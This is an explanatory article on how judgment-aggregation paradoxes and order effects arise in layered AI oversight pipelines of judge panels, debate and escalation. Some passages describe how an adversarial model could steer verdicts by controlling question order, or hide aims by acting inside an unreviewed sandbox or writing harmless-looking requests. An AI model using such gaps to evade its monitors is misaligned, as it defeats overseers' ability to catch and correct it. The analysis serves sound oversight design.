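# Aggregation paradoxes in layered AI oversight and debate

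## How AI oversight pipelines combine verdicts

An oversight pipeline is a sequence of stages that turns many AI outputs, and many judgments about them, into one verdict or one chosen output. A company might sample eight answers to a question from a language model, have other models compare the answers in pairs, put the winner before a panel of three more models, and bring in a person only when the panel disagrees. Every stage takes in several things and passes on fewer, which theorists call aggregation. Aggregation can produce paradoxes. For example, people who each hold consistent views can arrive at a contradictory collective view, and a committee can reach different decisions from the same opinions depending on the order of its votes. Most of the theory was developed for elections, juries and committees, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the voters being human. Dietrich and List (2026),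 in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, include combining inputs from several AI agents among the problems their theory covers.

### Why models check other models

Part of the reason is volume. An OpenAI model reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the model was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once model reviewers covered nearly all of them, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

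Some AI outputs are also difficult for people to check. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's research roadmap on severe AI risks, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted. But if a second model points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can judge those lines quickly.

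AI oversight pipelines assume that checking work takes less computation than producing it. Trębacz and colleagues found some support for this assumption. Their reviewer used a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code and caught a large share of the serious bugs in the test set. But the test set included only bugs that people had already found. When the team reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, which is a problem because oversight is needed for the model-written code.

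Most oversight pipelines end with a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that this person is fast becoming the weakest part of the pipeline, because outputs are growing longer, more complex and more strategically optimised while people judge them under time pressure. One response is to add more layers of models between the output and the person.

### One judge, then several

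The smallest part of an oversight pipeline is a judge model, a language model that scores, compares or approves outputs. Shah and colleagues use the term both for models that supply a training signal and for models that monitor a system in use. The judge receives a prompt containing the task, the output and instructions, and computes a probability for every possible next token, the unit of text that a language model emits. In single scoring, the relevant tokens are the numbers on a scale, such as 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two outputs, and the judge picks one or declares a tie. Designers often run each comparison twice with the order swapped, because judge models tend to favour an output for its position in the prompt.

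This first step loses information. Suppose a judge puts probability 0.6 on a score of 4 and 0.4 on a 5 for one answer. For another answer, it puts 0.5 on a 4, 0.3 on a 3 and 0.2 on a 1. If the pipeline records only the most likely score, both answers get a 4, although their averages are 4.4 and 3.1. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that two distributions with different amounts of uncertainty can yield the same discrete score but different averages. The theorem is modest, since one example is enough to prove it. In practice, the lost information seems to be useful. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the average beat the most likely score for single outputs, pairs and lists. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually did better. A yes-or-no verdict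 is even cruder. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes it as a one-bit version of the judge's probability, so 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes".

A panel is a set of judges whose separate verdicts are combined by a fixed rule. Dietrich and List define such a rule as a function F from individual judgments to a collective one, J = F(J₁, …, Jₙ). Majority voting, taking the median, and letting one fixed judge decide everything are all such functions. People build panels hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes, which a vote would cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how independent the votes are.

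The aggregation rule F can change the result even when every judge's opinion stays the same. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation by language models, takes the median of three judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot skew the result. When one judge comes from the same vendor as the model under test, the benchmark excludes that judge and averages the other two scores. *DLawBench* also recomputed 168,383 three-judge scores using the mean instead of the median. On the two measures that require the most case-specific professional judgment, more than half the scores changed by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

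### Picking or writing one output

In best-of-n, a model produces n candidate outputs and the pipeline keeps the one that a judge or scoring model rates highest. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that no evaluator can recover a good answer missing from the candidates, and that a misaligned evaluator may favour bad ones.

The argument for comparing two answers side by side is that flawed answers can each look plausible when a judge reads them separately. A knockout removes the loser of each match, so n candidates need n − 1 matches. Seeding is the placement of candidates in the knockout, which determines who can meet whom and when. In a round-robin, every candidate meets every other, and the pipeline can then keep the one with the most wins. The knockout is appealing because it needs fewer matches, seven for eight candidates instead of 28. Guan and Du (2026),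 in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, use a knockout in which a panel decides each match. Each judge compares the two candidates on one aspect, such as logical soundness, and the panel's vote determines who advances.

In a synthesis stage, a model reads several outputs or verdicts and writes a new one that may match none of them. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) repeat this merging over several rounds in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*. They point out that a line of reasoning with a wrong answer can still contain correct steps, which selection would discard. *Archon* (2024) treats generators, verifiers and synthesis models, which it calls "fusers", as components that a designer can stack in layers. Synthesis is harder to analyse than a vote. We can work out the result of majority rule for every possible set of ballots,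 but what a model will write after reading five conflicting verdicts depends on the wording of the prompt and perhaps on the order of the verdicts, and nobody can list the results in advance.

### Debate and escalation

The word "debate" covers two arrangements. In multi-agent debate, several models exchange arguments and then settle on an answer. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds that most systems choose that answer by majority vote, by a judge or by consensus. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method, in which a judge always decides. Two copies of a model try to expose flaws in each other's output, and the judge, a person or a weaker model, only has to assess the flaws they point out. The method requires lying to be harder than refuting a lie, an assumption that Shah and colleagues treat as an open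 research question.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate with one proposer and one critic on code and logic problems. The proposer writes a solution and argues for it, the critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge labels the solution right or wrong. In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with a judge that saw only the proposer's case. In the other two pairings, debate had no effect. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and where the judge checked the critic's claims before relying on them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that dropping the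 rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique.

Escalation reserves expensive overseers for the cases that need them. In the design that Shah and colleagues sketch, a cheap judge screens every case and passes the ones it flags to slower, more precise judges. The cheap judge should miss very little, even if it raises many false alarms. The scheme depends on that judge reliably signaling its own uncertainty, which language models do inconsistently.

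*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of a system in use, covering 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, an environment with fixed permissions, and needed no review. A separate reviewing agent judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The earlier stages therefore determined which three of the 10,000 actions reached a person. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden aims could act inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed, or write a request that appears harmless.

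### Functions inside functions

Each of these parts is a function, and a pipeline nests them. Take four candidates, o₁ to o₄, and three judges. Write J₁(a, b) for the first judge's preference between a and b. The winner of a match is then

W(a, b) = majority of J₁(a, b), J₂(a, b), J₃(a, b)

and the winner of the knockout is

w = W( W(o₁, o₂), W(o₃, o₄) ).

Suppose three further judges now approve or reject w, and a person decides whenever they are not unanimous. With A₁, A₂ and A₃ for their votes, the final verdict is

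V = E( A₁(w), A₂(w), A₃(w) ),

where E returns the panel's answer if all three agree and the person's answer otherwise.

Each match in the innermost brackets returns only the winner's name, whether the win was 3–0 or 2–1, so the final match receives two candidates and no margins. Depending on the results, o₁ may never be compared with o₃. The approving panel receives only w, so it cannot tell whether a better candidate lost in the first round. The person also receives w, but only when the panel splits, so a unanimous mistake by the panel never reaches them.

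With eight candidates, Guan and Du's tournament has seven matches. Five judge models decide each match, and each compares the two candidates in both orders, so the tournament collects 70 answers. It reduces them to one name out of eight, which is three bits of information. A pipeline is meant to discard some information, since an overseer who wanted all 70 answers would not need one, but later stages cannot recover what an earlier stage dropped.

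Commercial pipelines have the same nested form. Anthropic's documentation for *Code Review* describes several agents that search a code change in parallel, each for a different class of problem. A verification step then filters out false alarms, and further steps remove duplicates and rank the remaining problems by severity. The pipeline returns a list of comments that neither approves nor blocks the change. A customer who wants a gate can build one from the count of important findings, which reduces the whole list to whether that count is zero.

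### Three judges and one code change

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix how a program reads dates. Three judge models each check whether the agent's change does what the person asked (P) and whether it stays within the scope of the request (Q). The pipeline should accept the change only if both P and Q hold.

| | P: does what was asked | Q: stays within its remit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes |
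| Judge 2 | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes |

Judge 2 might find that the program now reads the dates correctly but that the agent also changed a settings file. Judge 3 might consider that change part of the job but find a date that the program still misreads. Each judge is consistent, and all three apply the same standard for acceptance.

The designer still has to choose how the pipeline reaches a verdict. The panel could vote on P and Q separately and derive the verdict from the two results, which is a premise-based rule. Each judge could instead derive a verdict alone, with the panel voting only on those verdicts, which is a conclusion-based rule. The pipeline could also check one requirement first and stop if the change fails it, or pass all three reviews to a synthesis model.

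The verdicts from any of these designs can be checked for logical consistency. For the code change, the pipeline's positions on P, Q and acceptance should fit the rule that connects them. For a ranking, preferences should be transitive, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A majority cycle violates transitivity because one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

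Even when every judge's views stay the same, a pipeline's verdict can change with the sequence of questions, the seeding, or the way nine judges are divided into panels. The outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the order in which the pipeline decides its questions. A rule that combines all the judgments at once has no order to change, but a pipeline works in stages. A knockout can look consistent because it always produces exactly one winner, yet a different seeding can produce a different winner.

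A participant might also act strategically to change the verdict. A judge might misreport its view. An agenda setter, who decides which questions or options come up and in what order, might choose an order that favors the verdict it wants. The worrying case for oversight is an adversarial model inside the pipeline that tries to bring about a verdict its overseers would not want. To exploit path dependence, the model would need some control over the order and a fair idea of how the judges will vote.

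A pipeline also needs to be accurate. One that rejected every code change would be consistent, unaffected by order and impossible to manipulate, but it would be useless because it would reject good changes too. Dietrich and List treat tracking the truth as a separate challenge from inconsistency and strategic voting. Most experiments on model judges measure accuracy, and a high score doesn't show that a pipeline is consistent, unaffected by order or resistant to manipulation.

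## Theory: how consistent judges produce an inconsistent verdict

In the code-change example, P and Q each pass by two votes to one, but only Judge 1 thinks that both hold.

| | P: does what was asked | Q: stays within its remit | Accept (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Given the same opinions, the premise-based rule accepts the change and the conclusion-based rule rejects it. A pipeline that records the majority view in every column produces a contradiction: the change meets both requirements, meeting both is enough to pass, and the change fails.

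With three or more requirements, the premise-based rule can even produce a verdict that every judge opposes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet every condition wins by two votes to one, so the premise-based rule requires the sacrifice. A panel that checks code against three requirements could likewise accept a change that all its judges would reject. This can't happen with only two requirements, because any two majorities of the same panel share at least one judge, who would accept the change.

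### From a courtroom puzzle to a general problem

The law professors Kornhauser and Sager (1986) noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. In their best-known example, a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. When opinions split as in the table, a vote on liability clears the defendant, but separate votes on the two issues lead to liability. Kornhauser later called this the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar observations to Poisson in 1837 and to the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921.

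For lawyers, the puzzle was whether judges should vote on the case or on the issues. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, explains that voting on the case respects the judges' final views, while voting on the issues gives the court a rationale. He adds that the legal literature has no clear-cut solution.

In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the puzzle to any group that reasons its way to a decision, and called it the discursive dilemma. He also shifted the focus from the conflict between two voting methods to the contradiction among all the propositions the group accepts. Mongin thinks this second change, though small, had larger consequences than the first, because it removes the need to say which propositions are premises and which are conclusions.

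In an AI pipeline, the questions often have no such labels. Suppose three judge models review a chatbot's answer. The first finds that the answer gives medical advice and that medical advice needs a source, so the answer needs one. The second finds that the answer gives medical advice but that such advice needs no source. The third finds that medical advice needs a source but that this answer contains no medical advice. Majorities then hold that the answer gives medical advice, that medical advice needs a source, and that this answer doesn't need one.

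### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that no rule can avoid the contradiction if it keeps certain basic features of majority voting.

Here Jᵢ is the set of propositions that judge i accepts, J is the panel's set, and F is again the aggregation rule. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The panel votes on at least P, Q, P ∧ Q and ¬(P ∧ Q). List and Pettit ask the panel's set to meet three standards, which they assume every judge's own set already meets:

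- Completeness: for every proposition φ put to the vote, J contains φ or ¬φ.
- Consistency: J never contains both φ and ¬φ.
- Deductive closure: if the propositions in J entail another proposition put to the vote, J contains that one too.

They also place three conditions on F:

- Universal domain: F gives a result for every possible combination (J₁, …, Jₙ) of complete, consistent and closed sets.
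- Anonymity: F(J₁, …, Jₙ) stays the same if the judges swap their sets among themselves.
- Systematicity: a single function f decides every proposition, using only the votes on that proposition. So φ is in J exactly when f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1, where δᵢ(φ) is 1 if judge i accepts φ and 0 otherwise.

For any panel of two or more judges, no F meets all of these demands.

The code-change votes show why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that F must treat any two propositions with the same number of votes the same way. P, Q and ¬(P ∧ Q) each have two votes, the last from Judges 2 and 3, so F must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, P and Q entail P ∧ Q, which contradicts ¬(P ∧ Q). If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept P ∧ Q, which entails P, a proposition F did not accept.

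Larger odd panels fail in the same way. We can add judges in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, and the three counts stay equal. An even panel fails when its judges split equally over P ∧ Q, because F must then accept both P ∧ Q and its negation, or neither.

The argument does not depend on a majority threshold, since a two-thirds rule and a unanimity rule also fail. The most doubtful condition is systematicity, which List and Pettit themselves call demanding. Systematicity requires the panel to decide acceptance without looking at the votes on P and Q, even though those votes are plainly relevant.

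### Which sets of questions escape

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives a test for whether majority voting can produce an inconsistent verdict from consistent judges. It depends on groups of propositions that are contradictory together but become compatible if any one is removed. If no such group has three or more members, consistent judges always produce a consistent majority verdict.

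The code-change panel fails this test because "P", "Q" and "reject" clash only when all three are present. A single yes-or-no approval passes, and so does a list of unrelated checks with no overall verdict. Questions linked only in pairs also pass. For example, every judge who believes a program's tests ran successfully also believes it compiles, so "it compiles" can never get fewer votes than "the tests ran successfully". A majority cycle, however, is a clash among three propositions, "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Grandi finds a structure common to majority cycles, the discursive dilemma and two other voting paradoxes. A version of Arrow's theorem about rankings also follows from the theory of judgments.

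Later theorems weaken the conditions on F. Dropping anonymity helps very little. As List reports, Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the panel always adopts one fixed judge's set. Other theorems replace systematicity with independence, which lets F treat propositions differently as long as the result on each depends only on the votes on that proposition.

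Mongin calls the main result of this kind the "canonical theorem". It applies to path-connected sets of questions, in which a chain of entailments leads from any proposition to any other, with help from further propositions in the set. For these sets, a rule must be a dictatorship if it is independent, always gives a complete and consistent result, respects unanimous votes, and never drops a proposition because it gained support. If the questions are not path-connected, at least one non-dictatorial rule meets all these conditions.

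A small design choice can determine whether a panel escapes. If the judges vote on P, Q, acceptance and the principle that connects them, their questions are path-connected. If the designer fixes that principle in advance, the questions are not path-connected, and a unanimity rule works. Under this rule, a requirement passes only if every judge passes it, and the change passes only if every judge accepts it. Every judge accepts the change exactly when every judge passes both P and Q, so the results are always consistent. In the running example, P, Q and the change all fail. The rule is very strict, since one mistaken judge can fail a requirement that everyone else passes. It also breaks systematicity, because "P" needs three votes while "not P" needs one.

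### Scores and estimates

Many judge models give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and the same problem arises with scores. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker (x), number of workers (y) and total output (z). Each expert's estimates satisfy z = x × y.

| | x (thousand euros) | y (million workers) | z (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
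| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

The medians of x and y multiply to 2,756 billion, but the median of z is 2,900 billion. The averages of x and y multiply to 3,090 billion, but the average of z is about 3,016 billion. A rubric that scores risk as likelihood times severity has the same structure, so a panel's combined risk score may not equal its combined likelihood times its combined severity.

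Rubrics that add points behave differently, because the average total always equals the sum of the average criterion scores. But the median total can be far from the sum of the median criterion scores. Suppose one judge gives an answer 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, another gives it 2 and 5, and a third gives it 2 and 2. The median is 2 on each criterion, for a sum of 4, but the median total is 7.

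Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for such cases. When three or more variables are connected in a way that doesn't reduce to links between pairs, no aggregation rule satisfies all six of the theorem's conditions. Universality requires the rule to handle every combination of consistent estimates, collective rationality requires it to return consistent estimates, and anonymity requires it to treat the judges equally. Issuewise independence requires the result for each variable to depend only on the estimates of that variable.

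The other two, less familiar conditions are pairwise neutrality and reinforcement monotonicity. Pairwise neutrality applies when a panel is split into two camps, each holding a different complete set of estimates. If one camp's set wins, that camp must also win if the two camps swap sets. Reinforcement monotonicity requires that the result stay the same when a judge switches to the panel's own estimate. Averaging violates this condition. If half the judges say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, and a judge who moves from 10 to 15 raises the average above 15. Averaging can work for rubrics that add points because it violates this condition.

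Violating issuewise independence also leaves a rule open to strategic misreporting. A second theorem in the same paper shows that an immune rule must satisfy both issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Combined with the impossibility result, this means that no immune rule satisfies the other four conditions for connected variables.

Dietrich and List nevertheless conclude that the median "performs reasonably well". It needs only an ordering of the possible values, so it works for letter grades, and a few wild estimates can't move it far. For an odd panel, the median is also the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. Judges can't bring a variable's median closer to their sincere estimate by exaggerating.

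Dietrich and List first argue for the median's accuracy under ideal conditions. They assume that judges err independently, are equally reliable, and each have a better than even chance of not overestimating a value and a better than even chance of not underestimating it. As the panel grows, the median's accuracy then rises toward certainty, and contradictions disappear because the true values are consistent. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, since judges share evidence and some situations mislead everyone. Under weaker assumptions, larger panels still do better on questions where judges tend to be competent, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. A question that misleads every judge model will also mislead a large panel of them, and the panel's verdicts are no longer guaranteed to become consistent as it grows.

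### Does it matter if no single judge is inconsistent?

One reply is that nothing has gone wrong. Each majority is a different pair of judges: Judges 1 and 2 for P, Judges 1 and 3 for Q, and Judges 2 and 3 against acceptance. No judge holds the contradictory set of views. On this view, the majority isn't a mind that could contradict itself, and the panel should vote on the question that matters.

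This is right about the judges, and the contradiction doesn't show that any of them reasoned badly. But later stages of a pipeline usually receive the results without the ballots. A synthesis model might have to explain a record that reads "does what was asked: yes; within remit: yes; decision: reject". A coding agent that gets the same record as feedback learns that its change was rejected but not what to fix. Without the ballots, both have to treat the combined record as one set of findings.

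Findings can also accumulate over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes constrain that decision. A pipeline that reuses a panel's stored findings as precedents is constrained in the same way, even if the panel never considers connected questions at the same time.

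The objection has more force against premise-based voting, whose reliability depends on how well the question is divided into parts. Two judges may see the same fault but count it against different requirements. Suppose the agent's change discards time zones. One judge counts this as failing to do what was asked, and another as an alteration nobody requested. Each requirement then gets only one complaint and passes, so the panel accepts the change even though two of its three judges found the same fault.

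### Ways out, and what each costs

A designer who wants a coherent record has to give something up. One option is to rely on the judges' views being similar enough. Majority voting is consistent if the judges can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it, a condition theorists call unidimensional alignment. The majority then agrees with the middle judge on every proposition. Dietrich and List use a related condition for scores, under which a judge who scores higher than another on one variable never scores lower on a different one.

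Judges who differ only in strictness satisfy both conditions. The code-change judges don't, because Judges 2 and 3 object to different things. Hoping for alignment is therefore in tension with choosing varied models so that they catch different faults. A designer also can't guarantee alignment in advance because, as List says, whether a group's opinions fit such a pattern is an empirical question.

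A panel can also leave some questions undecided by requiring more than a simple majority. If the largest irreducible clash involves k propositions, a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For the code change, k is 3, so a finding needs more than two thirds of the votes. On a panel of nine, that means at least seven votes, so at most two judges oppose any finding that passes. Three clashing findings would therefore face at most six objections in total, and at least three judges would have to accept all three findings, which a consistent judge cannot do.

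The drawback is stalemate. A panel of three would need unanimity, and in the running example it would decide nothing. Even the nine-judge panel could accept P and Q with seven votes each while only five judges accept the change, so the panel would accept both premises but reach no verdict. If the designer also counts whatever follows from the panel's findings as accepted, the change passes on five votes, and the rule is no longer systematic. Stalemate is less of a problem for an oversight pipeline than for a government, because the pipeline can send undecided cases to a person. List and Pettit consider a similar arrangement for human groups, in which one member has authority to settle the cases where a paradox arises.

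Premise-based voting gives up independence instead. Its result is consistent as long as the premises are logically independent. The designer must choose the premises, and the choice can change the result. In the output example, voting on x and y gives a total output of 2,756 billion euros. Voting on y and z gives 2,900 billion, which implies output of about 111,500 euros per worker, compared with the median estimate of 106,000. Dietrich and List find the method most plausible when it is clear which variables depend on which, and less plausible for complex systems such as the climate.

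Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument* that the result of premise-based voting can also depend on how far back in the reasoning the panel votes. Suppose the edit to the settings file is within the remit if the person asked for it or if the task required it. One judge thinks the person asked for it, another thinks the task required it, and the third thinks neither. A majority rejects each reason, so a vote on the reasons puts the edit outside the remit, while a direct vote on the remit puts it inside. More generally, if a panel takes connected questions one at a time and lets earlier answers bind later ones, the outcome can be path-dependent.

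Conclusion-based voting avoids these choices by recording only the final vote. But the panel then produces no agreed reasons, so a person who wants to challenge the verdict has nothing specific to dispute.

Distance-based rules keep all the questions together. They search the consistent records for the one closest to the judges' own, usually by counting the answers on which two records differ. Here are the totals for the code change:

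| Record (P, Q, accept) | Differences from Judges 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2, 0, 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |

The majority's record (yes, yes, no) would total only 3, but it is ineligible because it is inconsistent. Three records tie. One accepts the change and two reject it, so the verdict depends on the tie-breaking rule.

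It also depends on how the designer measures distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Duddy and Piggins that the simple count counts one disagreement twice. Judges 1 and 2 differ on acceptance only because they differ on Q. If distance is the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one record into another, the totals in the table become 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the pipeline accepts the change. Distance-based rules are also vulnerable to strategic misreporting when they use the simple count. They can take a lot of computation too, which hardly matters for three questions, which have only eight possible records, but could matter for a long checklist.

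### Which rule finds the truth more often

None of this determines whether the pipeline should have accepted the code change. In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compare the two voting rules, assuming there is a correct answer. They prove that premise-based voting is always better at reaching the correct answer for the right reasons, meaning with both premises judged correctly. If only the conclusion has to be correct, premise-based voting is usually more reliable, but conclusion-based voting sometimes is.

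A small calculation with their formulas shows how the two compare. Take three judges who are each right about P with probability 0.7 and right about Q with probability 0.7, all independently. A majority is right about one requirement with probability

M = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If the change is good, the premise-based panel accepts it when a majority is right about each requirement, which has probability 0.784², or about 61.5%. Under the conclusion-based rule, a judge votes for a good change only if that judge gets both requirements right, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. At least two of the three judges do so, and the panel accepts the change, 48.5% of the time.

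| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a good change | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Accepts a change that fails one requirement | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Accepts a change that fails both | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| Gives the right verdict overall, if each requirement holds half the time | 80.7% | 80.9% |

The two rules have almost identical overall scores but make quite different errors. When acceptance requires every condition to hold, a conclusion-based panel never accepts a change that a premise-based panel would reject, because a majority who think every condition holds is also a majority for each condition. Switching to the premise-based rule can therefore only add acceptances, of both good and bad changes. A designer who mainly fears accepting bad changes has a reason to prefer the conclusion-based rule, even when a benchmark of overall accuracy shows no difference.

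Which panel does better also depends on how often the requirements hold. If each requirement holds 90% of the time, the premise-based panel gives the right verdict in 65.7% of cases and the conclusion-based panel in 56.2%. If each holds only 20% of the time, the figures are 90.1% and 92.8%. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the conclusion-based rule tends to do better with small panels, less competent judges and demanding standards. Part of its advantage comes from judges who fail a bad change on the wrong requirement but still vote the right way.

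Adding more judges of the same quality would make the conclusion-based panel worse at recognising good changes. Each judge votes for a good change with probability 0.49, just under half, so a large enough panel would reject almost all of them, while a premise-based panel of that size would accept almost all of them. With two requirements, adding judges helps the conclusion-based panel recognise good changes only if each judge is more than about 71% accurate per requirement (the square root of one half). With five requirements, the threshold rises to about 87%.

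These figures assume that judges make their mistakes independently. At the opposite extreme, if the three judge models always give the same answers, the paradox cannot occur and both rules return the verdict of a single judge. With the same 70% accuracy, that judge would accept 49% of good changes and 21% of changes that fail one requirement.

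## Theory: how the order of questions changes the verdict

A panel that votes on P, Q and acceptance separately can produce a contradictory record. A pipeline can avoid that by taking the questions one at a time and treating each answer as settled before moving to the next. Its record is then always consistent, but it may depend on the order of the questions.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) describes this procedure precisely. The panel has an initial disposition on each proposition, which is the answer it would give if it considered that proposition alone and could be the majority view. The decision path is the order in which the propositions come up. When a disposition conflicts with earlier answers, the earlier answers override it, a rule List calls priority to the past.

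Write δ(φ) = 1 if the panel has a disposition to accept φ, and δ(φ) = 0 if it doesn't. Let Φₜ be the set of propositions accepted after t steps, starting from an empty Φ₀. At step t, the panel considers φₜ:

- If Φₜ₋₁ entails φₜ, the panel accepts φₜ.
- If Φₜ₋₁ entails ¬φₜ, the panel accepts ¬φₜ.
- If Φₜ₋₁ entails neither, the panel accepts φₜ when δ(φₜ) = 1 and adds nothing when δ(φₜ) = 0.

### The code change in three orders

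For the code change, majorities of two to one favour P, Q and rejection. The designer has fixed the rule that the change passes exactly when both P and Q hold. Here are three possible orders:

| Order | First answer | Second answer | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, verdict | P holds | Q holds | Accept, though two judges would reject |
| Verdict, P, Q | Reject | P holds | Q fails, though two judges pass it |
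| Verdict, Q, P | Reject | Q holds | P fails, though two judges pass it |

The other three orders produce no new records, because the panel always overrules its majority on whichever question comes last. The panel accepts the change under two of the six orders and rejects it under the other four. The record also matches Judge 1's views if the verdict comes last, Judge 2's if Q does, and Judge 3's if P does.

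The coding agent would respond differently to the two rejections. If the recorded reason is that Q fails, the agent might undo its edit to the settings file. If the recorded reason is that P fails, it might look for a date that the program still misreads.

### A tax rise that nobody wanted

List adapts an example from Pettit about a three-member government. One member wants to spend more on education and health care, another on education and defence, and the third on health care and defence. All three oppose a tax rise and agree that increasing all three budgets would require one.

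Suppose the government votes on taxes in January and unanimously rejects a rise. It approves more money for education in February and for health care in March. In April a majority also favours more money for defence, but the government has to refuse because it has already ruled out the tax rise that would pay for it. If the three spending increases come up before the tax vote, all of them pass, and the government then has to raise taxes, which every member opposes.

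### When the order matters

A process is weakly path-dependent if two decision paths lead to different sets of accepted propositions. It is strongly path-dependent if one path leads the panel to accept some proposition φ and another leads it to accept ¬φ.

List proves that strong path dependence is possible exactly when the panel's dispositions are jointly inconsistent, meaning that the propositions it would accept one by one can't all be true. If they can't, they include two groups, each consistent by itself, one of which entails some proposition φ and the other ¬φ. A panel that starts with the first group accepts all of it and then φ, while a panel that starts with the second ends up accepting ¬φ. Conversely, if a panel can reach φ on one path and ¬φ on another, then one consistent group of its dispositions entails φ and another entails ¬φ, so its dispositions are jointly inconsistent.

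A panel with consistent dispositions can still show weak path dependence if it isn't disposed to accept everything those dispositions entail. This happens in the nine-judge panel that needs seven votes for any finding if P and Q each have seven votes and acceptance has five. If the panel considers P and Q first, it accepts both, and together they entail acceptance, so the change passes. If it considers acceptance first, neither acceptance nor rejection has seven votes, and the panel records no verdict. In a pipeline that sends undecided cases to a person, the order would determine whether a person sees this change.

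List proves that no anonymous rule for groups can decide every question and also make the order irrelevant for every possible combination of judges' views. Suppose such a rule existed. Any proposition could come first, when no earlier answer constrains it, so its final answer would have to match the panel's disposition. The dispositions alone would then form a complete and consistent record for every combination of views, which the List–Pettit theorem rules out.

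This result assumes systematicity, so it doesn't cover the strict unanimity rule for code changes. That rule always produces complete and consistent records, so the order of questions makes no difference.

The theorem shows that the order matters for some combinations of views, but it doesn't estimate how often judge models would produce those combinations. It also assumes that every judge's views stay fixed. A judge model that revises its views after reading earlier findings would add a separate effect, which only experiments can measure.

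### Framing effects in a single judge

List's theorem about groups assumes that each judge is consistent. His theorem about inconsistent dispositions also applies to individuals. Gold and List (2004) use it in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain why people answer the same question differently when the wording changes.

In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, but when equivalent options were worded in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

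Gold and List suggest that someone might believe both that it isn't worth risking saving nobody and that it is unacceptable to condemn people to certain death. These principles conflict in this case. Describing the outcomes as lives saved may bring the first principle to mind, which favours the certain programme, while describing them as deaths may bring up the second, which favours the gamble. The person then chooses according to whichever principle they consider first.

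A framing effect of this kind requires a person with inconsistent dispositions and two wordings that lead that person along the two paths. Gold and List say the second condition needs more research. The experiment gave the two wordings to different groups, so it didn't show that any individual reversed a choice.

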